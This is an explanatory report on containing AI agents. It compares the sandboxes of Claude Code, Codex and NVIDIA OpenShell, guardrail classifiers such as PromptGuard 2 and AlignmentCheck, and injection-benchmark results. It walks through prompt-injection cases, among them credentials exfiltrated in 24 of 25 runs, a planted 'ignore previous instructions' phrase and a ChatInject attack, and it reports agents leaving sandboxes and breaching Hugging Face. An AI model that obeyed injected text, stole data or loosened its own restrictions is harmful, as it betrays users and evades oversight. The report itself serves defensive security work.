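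File and network limits depend on each other. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic explains that an agent with open network access could send out the private keys it finds on the computer. An agent that can change any file could alter the system to give itself network access.

Credentials such as the token can stay outside the sandbox. Claude Code has an optional feature called masking, which gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the token. When a command contacts the code-hosting site, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token in the outgoing request. If a hijacked agent sends an attacker everything it can read, the attacker gets the placeholder, which no server accepts, instead of the token.

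Masking stops the hijacked agent from stealing a token but not from misusing it. If the agent asks the code-hosting site to delete a project, the proxy may attach the real token to that request too. The cloud version of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is stricter. It makes secrets available during environment setup but removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The agent can't misuse the secrets, but it also can't do work that requires them.

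### Hard limits and model behaviour

In May 2026, Anthropic published a long account of its sandboxes, *How we contain Claude across products*, which Willison (2026) called "fantastic". It makes much the same distinction as the Frontier Model Forum, between defences that influence what an agent tends to do and fixed limits on what it can do.

Anthropic gives two figures to explain why it doesn't rely on supervision. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and auto mode, which replaces many of those requests, still misses about 17% of actions that go beyond the task. Anthropic also observed that people paid less attention as the number of requests grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

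An internal exercise from February 2026 is better evidence for hard limits. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Defences in the model are meant to detect instructions that conflict with the user's wishes, but these instructions came from the user. A sandbox could have stopped the theft by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outside address. The exercise tested only one prompt on an older model, but the reason for the failure is not specific to either.

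### Three products, three designs

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of its main agent products, depending on what the agent has to reach and how well its users can supervise it.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container that lasts for one session. A container is an isolated environment that normally shares the core of the host's operating system. Anthropic adds gVisor, an open-source layer that separates the container from that core more strictly. Because the code runs remotely, a hijacked agent can't touch the user's computer, but Claude also can't work on the user's local files.

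At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox that lets commands change files in the project folder without asking, but blocks network access by default. This cut permission requests by 84%. Users can still approve exceptions, which is reasonable for programmers who understand the commands.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, who often can't judge such commands. Anthropic therefore put it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The machine contains the folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder, but none of the user's other files. Users can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. Their passwords stay in the real computer's password store.

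Anthropic later gave up some isolation to make Cowork more reliable. It moved the agent program out of the virtual machine, because the whole product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. The code that Claude writes still runs inside. Anthropic also moved out local connectors, which are programs that link the agent to other software, and users or administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

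Isolation also made Cowork harder to monitor. Many companies run security software that checks employees' computers for suspicious activity, but it can't detect what happens inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

Across all three products, the widely used components held up, but the parts Anthropic built around them had flaws. This is a reason for a small team to write as little of its own sandbox as possible.

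### What Anthropic has released

Anthropic has released the code of the sandbox runtime that Claude Code uses. Anthropic offers it as a research preview and says it can also contain other agents, connectors and ordinary programs. The runtime relies on existing security features in macOS and Linux. The software package's record on Ecosyste.ms, *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime*, lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

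For Claude Code users, the sandbox has several important limits:

- It is off by default.
- It doesn't work directly on Windows, only in WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows.
- It covers shell commands, but not Claude's own file and web tools or local connectors. Those follow permission rules or run with the user's full access.
- Commands can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user restricts them.
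- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it.
- If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it outside.

Users can change most of these defaults. A company that wants a hard limit should at least make Claude Code refuse to start without the sandbox and turn off the option to retry commands outside it. Otherwise, the protection can be lost if a software package is missing or a user approves a request too quickly. Anthropic says the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary".

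Users can contain the tools that the built-in sandbox leaves out by running all of Claude Code inside the runtime or a reference container that Anthropic also provides. The container includes a firewall script and lets the agent work without a person approving each action. The runtime's Apache licence may not cover the container, so a company that wants to include the container in its own product would need to check the container's licence separately.

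Anthropic describes the sandboxes for claude.ai and Cowork but doesn't present them as code for others to reuse. Developers can still copy the general designs, since claude.ai uses gVisor, which is open source, and Cowork uses virtual machine software from Apple and Microsoft.

### Codex

OpenAI's Codex has stricter defaults than Claude Code. The table compares the two tools running on a user's own computer, based on documentation from May 2026 for Codex and October 2026 for Claude Code.

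| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| macOS and Linux | Yes | Yes |
| Windows | Only in WSL2 | In WSL2 or directly |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Network at first | No approved sites; usually asks about new ones | Off; asks for approval |
| If the user turns on network access | Each site still needs approval | Every site is open unless the user also turns on network rules |

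The risk in the last row is easy to miss. A Codex user who turns on network access to install one library also lets the agent reach every other site, unless they turn on a separate feature that restricts traffic to approved addresses. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that combine file and network rules, which should make it easier to set both together.

Codex protects some files even inside the project folder. For example, commands running in the sandbox can't change Codex's configuration or the project's version history. This makes it harder for a hijacked agent to loosen its own restrictions for the next session. Claude Code's sandbox has similar protections.

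OpenAI built a sandbox for Codex that supports Windows directly. InfoQ (2026) reports that the first version gave commands a special identity that could write only to chosen folders. OpenAI later added separate Windows accounts for running the agent's commands, with firewall rules to control their network access. This is a good reason for a company to prefer Codex if its programmers use Windows and don't want to work in WSL2.

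OpenAI publishes the Codex code in a repository it describes as open source. The repository includes an example container with a firewall that allows only listed addresses. OpenAI warns that if a user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside the container, a malicious project can steal anything there, including the user's Codex credentials. It recommends turning the sandbox off there only for trusted projects.

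Anthropic's runtime is easier to reuse in another company's agent than the Codex sandbox because it is a separate package made for that purpose. Codex has a command that runs other programs in its sandbox, but OpenAI presents it as a way to test the sandbox's restrictions.

### NVIDIA OpenShell

NVIDIA's OpenShell is a sandbox for agents from several developers. NVIDIA says Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenClaw can run in it unmodified. After an early preview, NVIDIA made OpenShell widely available in September 2026 as part of its Open Agent Safety Platform. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* gives the version as 0.1.0 and the licence as Apache 2.0.

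NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a system in which each agent runs in its own sandbox, and a supervisor outside the sandbox checks every request the agent sends out. A gateway manages many sandboxes at once, and a policy prover uses formal logic to check the policy rules.

Suppose a support agent has to read customer records but must never change them. The supervisor can allow read requests and block write requests, provided it has been set up to understand that type of traffic. A list of approved addresses can't separate the two, because both go to the same service. The supervisor also keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox, as Claude Code's masking does.

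Before the company adopts a new policy, the prover can check whether the policy allows any change to the records. The prover either shows that the policy stays within the company's limit or gives an example of an action that exceeds it. This is useful because a person reviewing a long policy can easily miss how two harmless-looking permissions combine. But the proof covers only the permissions in the prover's model of the service, so it may not account for a request that appears to read a record but also changes it.

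NVIDIA tested the system in 12 sessions totalling nine hours, in which agents tried to gain permission to change a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions about proposed permissions and wrongly approved one. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent changed the repository. The result is encouraging, but NVIDIA ran the test itself, with one target, and OpenShell had to correct the reviewer only once. The wrongly approved proposal was also malformed, so it's unclear whether OpenShell would have stopped a well-formed one.

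#### The part that needs NVIDIA hardware

OpenShell doesn't require NVIDIA chips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports that it runs on x86 and Arm processors, which nearly all ordinary computers use. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) relays a more cautious statement from NVIDIA that the software "can be extended" to Arm and Intel platforms, so a company should test it on its own machines before planning around it.

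Sentry, the platform's other main component, does need NVIDIA hardware. It runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles network traffic, and monitors the connection between the agent and its model. If the agent tries to leave its software sandbox, Sentry can isolate and stop it. A hijacked agent that took control of the main computer would still not control Sentry. NVIDIA says Sentry can respond within milliseconds, but HotHardware notes there are few details about what this means in practice. Sentry is optional, so a small company can use OpenShell without it.

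#### The Hugging Face claim

At the launch, NVIDIA executive Justin Boitano said that, "from what we know", the platform could have stopped OpenAI agents' July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He added the condition that the laboratories would have had to use it early on for testing models (ITPro, *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*).

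This claim comes from a company with a product to promote, and ITPro reports no test that supports it. It is plausible, because limits outside the agent are the right kind of defence against an agent that leaves its test environment. But the platform would have enforced only the rules the laboratory gave it, and the laboratory could have repeated any gap from its original sandbox.

### Misuse of permitted services

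Even a sandbox that works perfectly lets the agent misuse anything it is allowed to reach. For example, an agent with access to a code-hosting site can publish private code there.

Anthropic learned from an outside report that a hijacked agent in Cowork could send a user's files out through a service that Cowork needed and the sandbox correctly allowed. Anthropic now also checks that requests to this service belong to the user's own session. It concludes that approving an address means approving everything the agent can do there.

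An approved site that only supplies code libraries is safer than one where anyone can open an account and upload files. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only a site's name, not the contents of encrypted requests, so it can't tell a download from an upload. OpenShell's rules for reading and writing are more precise, but an agent can still send out stolen text in a web address.

The agent can also do damage without sending anything out. It can delete the files in its project folder or write instructions into notes that it will read in its next session. A sandbox also won't detect a false answer that the agent gives the user. The Indian Express' *Amid calls for 'pacing,' a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026) likewise says that NVIDIA's platform limits an agent's actions but doesn't prevent the model from making mistakes.

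### Skill and upkeep for a small team

The options differ greatly in how much work they require.

| Option | To set up | To maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's sandbox | Almost nothing on a supported system | Network rules and exceptions |
| Claude Code's sandbox | One command on macOS; usually two extra packages on Linux | Approved sites, protected credentials and exceptions |
| Anthropic's runtime around another agent | A programmer who can write and test file and network rules | Frequent updates to a research preview |
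| Reference containers | Basic knowledge of containers and firewalls | Updates to the container and its approved addresses |
| OpenShell | Someone who can run containers on a server and write access policies | A policy for each kind of agent, and updates to young software |
| Sentry | NVIDIA servers with BlueField-4 | Probably dedicated infrastructure staff |

Exceptions are likely to take the most time. The container program Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, nor do most programs that connect directly to a database. A user can exclude such a program from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access. A team that adds an exception whenever something fails may end up with a sandbox that restricts very little, so someone should review the exceptions regularly.

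Developers who reuse a sandbox also need to keep it up to date. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug that left the runtime's network limits unenforced in some configurations until version 0.0.16. By April 2026, Anthropic had published 45 versions in about six months. A small team can't study every version, but it can subscribe to security notices and install fixes promptly.

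Teams can also leave part of the work to a supplier. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a test version of a service in which Anthropic runs the agent program, while the tools run on the customer's servers or a sandbox provider's. The customer still has to decide what the tools may reach.

A company that serves several customers needs more than a sandbox on a programmer's laptop. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to use isolated environments such as virtual machines, with separate ones for users who must not share data. OpenShell's gateway is designed to manage many such environments. For a company with one agent and a few customers, a standard container or virtual machine for each customer is probably easier to maintain.

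Whichever option a team chooses, it should test the limits from inside the sandbox after every update. The agent should be unable to read a dummy password file outside its folder or reach a site that isn't on the list of allowed sites. Claude Code's documentation includes similar checks, and Codex has a command for running programs in its sandbox. These tests take a few minutes and would catch common mistakes, such as a sandbox that never started.

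## Guardrail models released by Meta and OpenAI

A guardrail model is a separate model that checks an agent's inputs or outputs. It can catch some of the misuse that a sandbox allows, such as an email that sends the wrong file to the wrong person. Anthropic keeps its probes for its own products, but Meta and OpenAI have released guardrail models that other companies can use with their own agents.

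### LlamaFirewall

LlamaFirewall is Meta's open-source set of guardrails for agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel agent asked to plan a beach trip. The agent opens a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside address. PromptGuard 2 scans the page first, and if it flags the text, LlamaFirewall drops the page. If PromptGuard 2 misses the instruction and the agent starts summarising the chat history, AlignmentCheck should detect that this is unrelated to planning a trip and stop the agent before it sends anything. A third part, CodeShield, checks code and is not used in this example.

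#### PromptGuard 2

PromptGuard 2 is a classifier that comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both small enough to run on an ordinary processor. It checks text for explicit tricks, such as "ignore previous instructions" or imitations of a prompt's special formatting. The first PromptGuard was also meant to detect any goal planted by an attacker, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user had asked for. Without that information, a classifier can't determine whether "Send the report to Anna" is an attack or the user's own wish.

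The narrower aim made the classifier much more accurate. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless English prompts, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's private test, compared with 21.2% for the first PromptGuard. The smaller version caught 88.7% and took about a fifth of the time. However, this test covered direct jailbreaks, so the 97.5% is weak evidence that the model would catch an injection written as a routine business email.

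#### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. The model receives the request, the agent's steps so far and the latest action. AlignmentCheck leaves out the text that tools return, which keeps most injected instructions out of the model's input. An injection can still reach the model if the agent repeats it in its own reasoning, so Chennabasappa and colleagues suggest scanning that reasoning with PromptGuard first.

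In one AgentDojo case, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent opened the first site, then one the user had never mentioned. AlignmentCheck approved the first visit and flagged the second. The agent had written down only its tool calls, not its reasoning, so AlignmentCheck can sometimes work with models that hide their reasoning. Meta expects it to be more accurate when the reasoning is visible.

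In Meta's own test, AlignmentCheck caught over 83% of hijackings and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless actions when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the judge. Small models raised far more false alarms, so a company can't save much money by using one as the judge. Meta calls AlignmentCheck experimental. Its instructions tell the judge to approve an action when in doubt. This reduces false alarms but probably helps an attacker whose goal resembles the user's, such as one who changes the account number on a payment the user requested.

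#### CodeShield

CodeShield uses fixed rules, not a language model, to find insecure patterns in code that an agent writes. For example, if a coding agent copies code from a web forum, and that code inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, CodeShield rejects it and the agent tries again until its code passes.

In a test with 50 samples of generated code per language, 96% of CodeShield's warnings were correct, and it found 79% of the insecure code. The first scan takes about 60 milliseconds and is enough for roughly 90% of cases at Meta, while the rest go to a slower scan. CodeShield may catch an attacker's code that contains a known weakness, but it mainly defends against careless programming. Meta lists malicious code execution among the risks it still wants to cover.

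### The AgentDojo result

Meta tested PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck, separately and together, on AgentDojo.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Together, the two guardrails stopped 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded. They also stopped about a tenth of the harmless tasks that the agents would have completed, and AlignmentCheck caused nearly all of that loss. If the guardrails had missed attacks independently of each other, about 1.2% of attacks would have got past both. The actual rate is only slightly higher, so each guardrail catches many attacks that the other misses.

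The test is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Meta replayed stored records of ten older models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and scanned them for violations rather than running any agents. All the attacks used planted text presented as important instructions, and nobody adapted them to the guardrails. Meta also counted an attack as stopped if either guardrail flagged the record at any point, so a warning that came after the damage could count.

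A replay also can't show what an agent would have done after a guardrail intervened. The task-completion figures come only from records without attacks, so they don't measure how often a protected agent still finishes its work when someone attacks it.

### When a filter throws away the document

A study from November 2026 measured this. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, compared several defences on 420 AgentDojo test cases. They ran five kinds of fixed attack against each defence. These are the results for PromptGuard around Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters:

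| Attack | Succeeded without a guardrail | Succeeded with PromptGuard | User's task finished without a guardrail | User's task finished with PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IgnorePrev | 25.24% | 0.00% | 45.95% | 19.52% |
| InjecAgent | 25.71% | 0.00% | 45.95% | 17.86% |
| ImportantMsgs | 27.38% | 20.00% | 50.48% | 37.62% |
| ToolKnow | 41.90% | 31.19% | 48.10% | 36.43% |
| ChatInject | 46.19% | 0.24% | 31.90% | 16.19% |

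The ChatInject attack imitates the markers that separate messages in a model's input. PromptGuard stopped it almost completely, but the agent finished only 68 of 420 user tasks (16.19%) under attack, compared with 134 without a guardrail. When nobody attacked it, the same agent finished 63.92% of tasks with PromptGuard in place.

The agent finished the fewest tasks in the rows where PromptGuard worked best. He et al. explain that when such detectors flag a tool output, they discard all of it, including the data the agent needs. *RAISED* (2026) describes a PromptGuard 2 set-up that replaces the entire flagged response with a short notice. If the response was an email with the customer's order and one planted sentence, the order disappears too. Giving the agent a more capable model would not solve this problem, because that model couldn't read the deleted text either.

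An attacker can exploit this behaviour. Suppose an agent compares suppliers by reading their websites, and one supplier posts "ignore previous instructions" in the comments on a rival's page. PromptGuard flags the page, and the agent leaves the rival out of its comparison. The attack success rate is still zero if the test counts an attack as successful only when the agent obeys the instruction.

A developer can reduce the damage by removing only the flagged passage. PromptGuard 2 reads at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* already recommends splitting longer texts. But part of the injection may remain in the next passage. The developer can also let the agent read the document after removing its tools for sending or changing anything. If neither option is practical, the agent should at least tell the user which document it couldn't read.

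The study also gives an outside check on Meta's result. PromptGuard reduced the success rate of the ImportantMsgs attack by only 27%, compared with 57% in Meta's test. Meta probably used the same attack, but the models and possibly the settings differed, so the figures don't conflict. Still, a company shouldn't assume it will get the larger reduction.

#### What else the study tested

The study was mainly about how developers train agents to resist injections. Two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each produced a collection of successful attacks on Qwen3-4B, and the team trained a separate copy of the model on each collection. PISmith's attacks had succeeded on about twice as many tasks, but the model trained on them was easier to hijack. Attacks that weren't in its training data succeeded in up to 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

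The likely reason is that both attackers kept rewording the same few tricks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports a difference of 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of only 40. The team chose those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be for ordinary tasks. The result is still a good reason to ask a vendor how many different techniques it tested, not only how many attacks.

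PIPETTE, a new training method, rewards the attacker for finding different techniques. Qwen3-4B trained with PIPETTE finished 58.10% of its tasks under ChatInject attacks, and 1.43% of the attacks succeeded. PIPETTE's developers made the comparison with PromptGuard themselves and didn't run adaptive attacks on PromptGuard. A company that rents a model through an API can't use PIPETTE, because it changes the model's weights.

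### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 to classify harmful or unwanted content, not to detect prompt injection. A developer using the model writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reads it together with a piece of text, then gives a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. If the forum changes its rules, it can edit the policy without training a new classifier.

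There are two versions, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Anyone can download them under the Apache 2.0 licence, though OpenAI's usage policy also applies.

In OpenAI's hardest test, a model has to judge the same text correctly under several policies at once. The 120b model did this 46.3% of the time and the 20b model 43.6%, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). GPT-5 with thinking scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, the model OpenAI uses internally for this work, scored 52.2%. The public models are therefore good for their size but noticeably weaker than OpenAI's internal model.

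Scores for a single policy are higher. Both versions reached an F1 score of 82.9% on a set of moderation examples from 2022 and about 80% on ToxicChat, a public test based on real questions to a chatbot. F1 combines the share of bad content that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. *PAM* (2025), an outside comparison, gives the smaller version an average F1 of 81% across seven tests of harmful content, close to OpenAI's figures.

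#### What it costs to run

The larger version needs an H100, an expensive data-centre chip, but TechInformed reports that the smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Companies can also rent the smaller version, which the price-comparison site AI Viewer listed at $0.075 per million input tokens in April 2026. At that price, checking 10,000 emails of 1,000 tokens each against a 1,000-token policy would cost about $1.50 for input, plus the cost of the model's reasoning and verdicts.

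For a small company, delay is probably a bigger problem than price, because the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to select content worth checking, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner after the user has already received an answer. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power in some launches. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than the reasoning model.

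#### Could it detect prompt injection?

A developer could write a policy that tells gpt-oss-safeguard to flag any text giving instructions to an AI agent. OpenAI has not published a score for this use, but one of its tests is a reason for caution. OpenAI gave the model a system message with instructions not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user message meant to make it say the phrase anyway. The larger version resisted 72.8% of these attempts and the smaller one 51.2%. Both did worse than the general models OpenAI made them from.

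OpenAI considers this weakness less important because the models are not meant for chatting with users. That makes sense for sorting forum posts, but a model that guards an agent has to read text written by attackers. The test used chat rather than classification, so the smaller version's 51.2% result does not measure how often it would resist attacks as a guardrail. A developer should measure that rate before relying on the model.

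### OpenAI's Guardrails library

OpenAI also publishes a free library called Guardrails, which checks for prompt injection, jailbreaks, personal information, off-topic requests and web addresses. Its MIT licence allows commercial use, but the prompt injection check calls a language model that the developer has to pay for.

The check runs before and after each tool call. If a user asks for the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to transfer $1,000, the check flags the transfer because it has nothing to do with the weather. If the weather tool returns the user's bank balance along with the temperature, the check flags that too. OpenAI's default is to block the flagged call or result and let the agent continue, but a developer can make the agent stop instead. Blocking a whole result may discard useful data, as PromptGuard does.

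OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reports that 99.86% of the default model's warnings are correct when it is set to catch 95% of attacks. This figure depends heavily on the mix of examples. The test contained 1,486 attacks, most of them from AgentDojo, and only 97 harmless conversations. On that mix, a detector that caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would also reach 99.86%. If only one conversation in 1,000 contained an attack, the same detector would raise about 21 false alarms for each attack it caught.

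OpenAI also publishes the share of attacks caught when at most 1% of harmless conversations cause a false alarm. That share is zero for the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, and 58% for GPT-5. The test included only 97 harmless conversations, so even one false alarm exceeds the 1% limit. The zero therefore doesn't mean that the check is useless, but a company would need far more harmless examples to find out how often the check would interrupt normal work.

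With the default model, half of the checks took longer than 1.5 seconds. An agent that makes ten tool calls needs 20 checks, which would add about 30 seconds if they ran one after another. GPT-5 is more accurate but takes more than twice as long. A company could save time by checking only the tools that send, delete or buy something, but the agent would then read the output of its other tools unchecked.

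### Why adoption is not evidence

HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, says that its Breeze AI tools use Purple Llama, the Meta project that includes LlamaFirewall. HubSpot doesn't publish test results showing how well this protects Breeze. Customers also can't tell from the name Purple Llama which protections Breeze uses, because the project's tools, such as PromptGuard and CodeShield, protect against very different problems.

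Meta's 1.75% attack success rate would not apply to Breeze, even if Breeze used PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck together. That figure depends on the models, the attacks and the guardrail's warning threshold. Breeze also has its own tools and data, and its developers decide what happens to a flagged document. A useful disclosure would give the success rate of attacks on Breeze and the share of customers' tasks it finishes, both with and without the guardrail.

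HubSpot at least discloses a component that many companies would not mention. But a buyer should treat its statement only as a description of the design, as with Google's account of the layers around Gemini.

### Licences, languages and upkeep

| Tool | Licence | Languages | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | Llama 4 Community License | Several for the 86M version, English for the 22M version | Still in Meta's documentation in August 2026 |
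| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI tested 14, but only in chat | Research preview from October 2025 |
| OpenAI Guardrails | MIT | No published results by language | Documentation had moved to new sites by July 2026 |

PromptGuard 2 has the most restrictive terms. Developers must accept Meta's licence before downloading it, according to *Prompt Guard*, a guide from Mozilla.ai. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* notes that the licence withholds some rights to multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text. PromptGuard 2 handles only text, but Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta used as the judge when testing AlignmentCheck, is multimodal. A company that wants to use Maverick, especially one based in Europe, should read the clause on multimodal models first. Llama 3.3 70B also performed well as a judge in Meta's tests.

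There is little evidence of how well any of the three tools works in languages other than English. Meta tested PromptGuard 2 on machine-translated attacks in eight languages, which may differ from what a native speaker would write. OpenAI's 14-language test of gpt-oss-safeguard measured general knowledge, not how well the model applies a policy. A company whose customers write in Polish or Thai would have to test any of these tools in those languages itself.

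PromptGuard 2 has replaced the first PromptGuard, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to switch. Meta has since moved from Llama to its Muse models, so it is uncertain how long the company will keep updating PromptGuard 2, which belongs to the Llama line. Without updates, a classifier trained in 2025 won't learn the new phrasings that attackers keep inventing.

Newer guardrails from other developers cover more of what agents do. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* describes a free set of four models that check for dangerous actions and data theft as well as prompt injection. Its developers tested the models in 133 languages and report F1 scores above 94% and a speed of about 50 milliseconds per check in the faster mode. The models are roughly 10 to 100 times the size of the larger PromptGuard 2 model.

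A detector that scores well on one kind of text may do poorly on another. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a comparison by Mozilla.ai, tested detectors on prompt injections in emails and in tables. It didn't include Meta's or OpenAI's tools. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails but only 2% of those in tables, while PIGuard caught at least 94% of each. The harmless examples came from a different collection and were not emails or tables, so the test doesn't measure how often PIGuard would flag harmless emails or tables.

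## What outside reviewers find missing

HubSpot names a guardrail but publishes no results for it, and many other companies that sell agents disclose about as little. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information about 30 widely used agents, including HubSpot's Breeze.

### The AI Agent Index

The Index covers 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise agents, which automate business tasks such as updating customer records. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields about each agent from documentation, websites, papers and demos. They used only information public by 31 December 2025 and didn't test the agents.

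Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* lists them as guardrails, sandboxing, risk evaluation, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across 30 agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

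| Public information found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty or another programme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Known incidents or reported security concerns | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| System card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |

Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Three others have documented testing, which leaves four in neither group. HubSpot's Breeze may be one of these four, because a firm called PacketLabs tried to break into it, but HubSpot didn't publish the method or the results.

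Agents that work with little supervision are not much better documented. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclosed safety evaluations for only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents. Perplexity's Comet browser, for example, carries out tasks without stopping for approval, and security researchers reported several injection vulnerabilities in it during 2025. Perplexity has published research on resisting prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself. Four other agents, including Breeze, can run on their own but have no documented way for a user to stop them.

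#### How far to trust the counts

The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study later in the paper, Staufer and colleagues count only two, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They probably meant four, since they name all four twice and Cambridge's announcement also lists them.

A blank entry means only that the researchers found nothing, so the developer may have done work they didn't find. A blank under known incidents may even be good news. The researchers also left out information about the underlying model, so an agent built on Claude gets no credit for the tests in Claude's system card. This rule is strict but reasonable, because those tests don't cover the agent's own tools and permissions.

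The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four made substantive comments, so some blanks may be uncorrected mistakes. Cambridge's February 2026 announcement reported 198 blanks among all 1,350 entries and five agents with known incidents, while the current paper reports 227 and eight. The group with the largest share of missing safety information also changed, from browser agents in the announcement to enterprise agents in the paper. Small differences between groups are therefore not very reliable.

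The Index's biggest limitation is that it predates GPT-Red, the Opus 5 card and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, so it can't show how much the largest developers disclose now. It is still the best evidence about the many companies that build agents on other companies' models.

### Figures that nobody can rank

Even when companies publish results, buyers often can't compare them. In May 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed about prompt injection:

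| Developer | What it tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and the browser | Attack success rates, with and without safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors, with known attacks | One robustness score |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Nothing published for prompt injection | A claim of greater resistance, without a number |
| Meta, Llama | Guardrails on AgentDojo | Attack success rates, with and without guardrails |

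OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 can't be compared directly with Anthropic's browser results, because OpenAI replayed known attacks on connectors, while Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers on a browser agent. OpenAI's score converts to an attack success rate of 3.7%. Attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A buyer who compared these rates would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's model is more than eight times as secure as Opus 4.8 without safeguards, or that Opus 4.8 with safeguards is about seven times as secure as OpenAI's model.

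Anthropic had the worst-looking number in this comparison partly because it published the most. Such comparisons give companies a reason not to publish, since a company with no published results can't look bad in them. VentureBeat sensibly advises buyers to treat any surface without a published rate as untested.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker has since reduced part of this problem by reporting results for several companies' models in the same unit. But it ranks models rather than finished agents, so buyers of agents still have no common measure for comparing them.

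#### Why overall transparency scores don't help

The documents are also hard to compare. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a buyer can't look up the same heading in every card.

Several groups have given each developer an overall score, but the scores disagree. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models judge how completely public documents covered a list of topics, and xAI scored about 80%, among the best. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave xAI 14 out of 100, tied for the lowest score. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded companies' safety practices, gave xAI an F.

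These results can all be right because they measure different things. Wan and colleagues ask about training data, computing power and how people use the model, among many other things. Mamirov and colleagues give more weight to whether a card covers risks such as cyberattacks and deception. A company can cover those risks fully in its card and still keep its training data secret.

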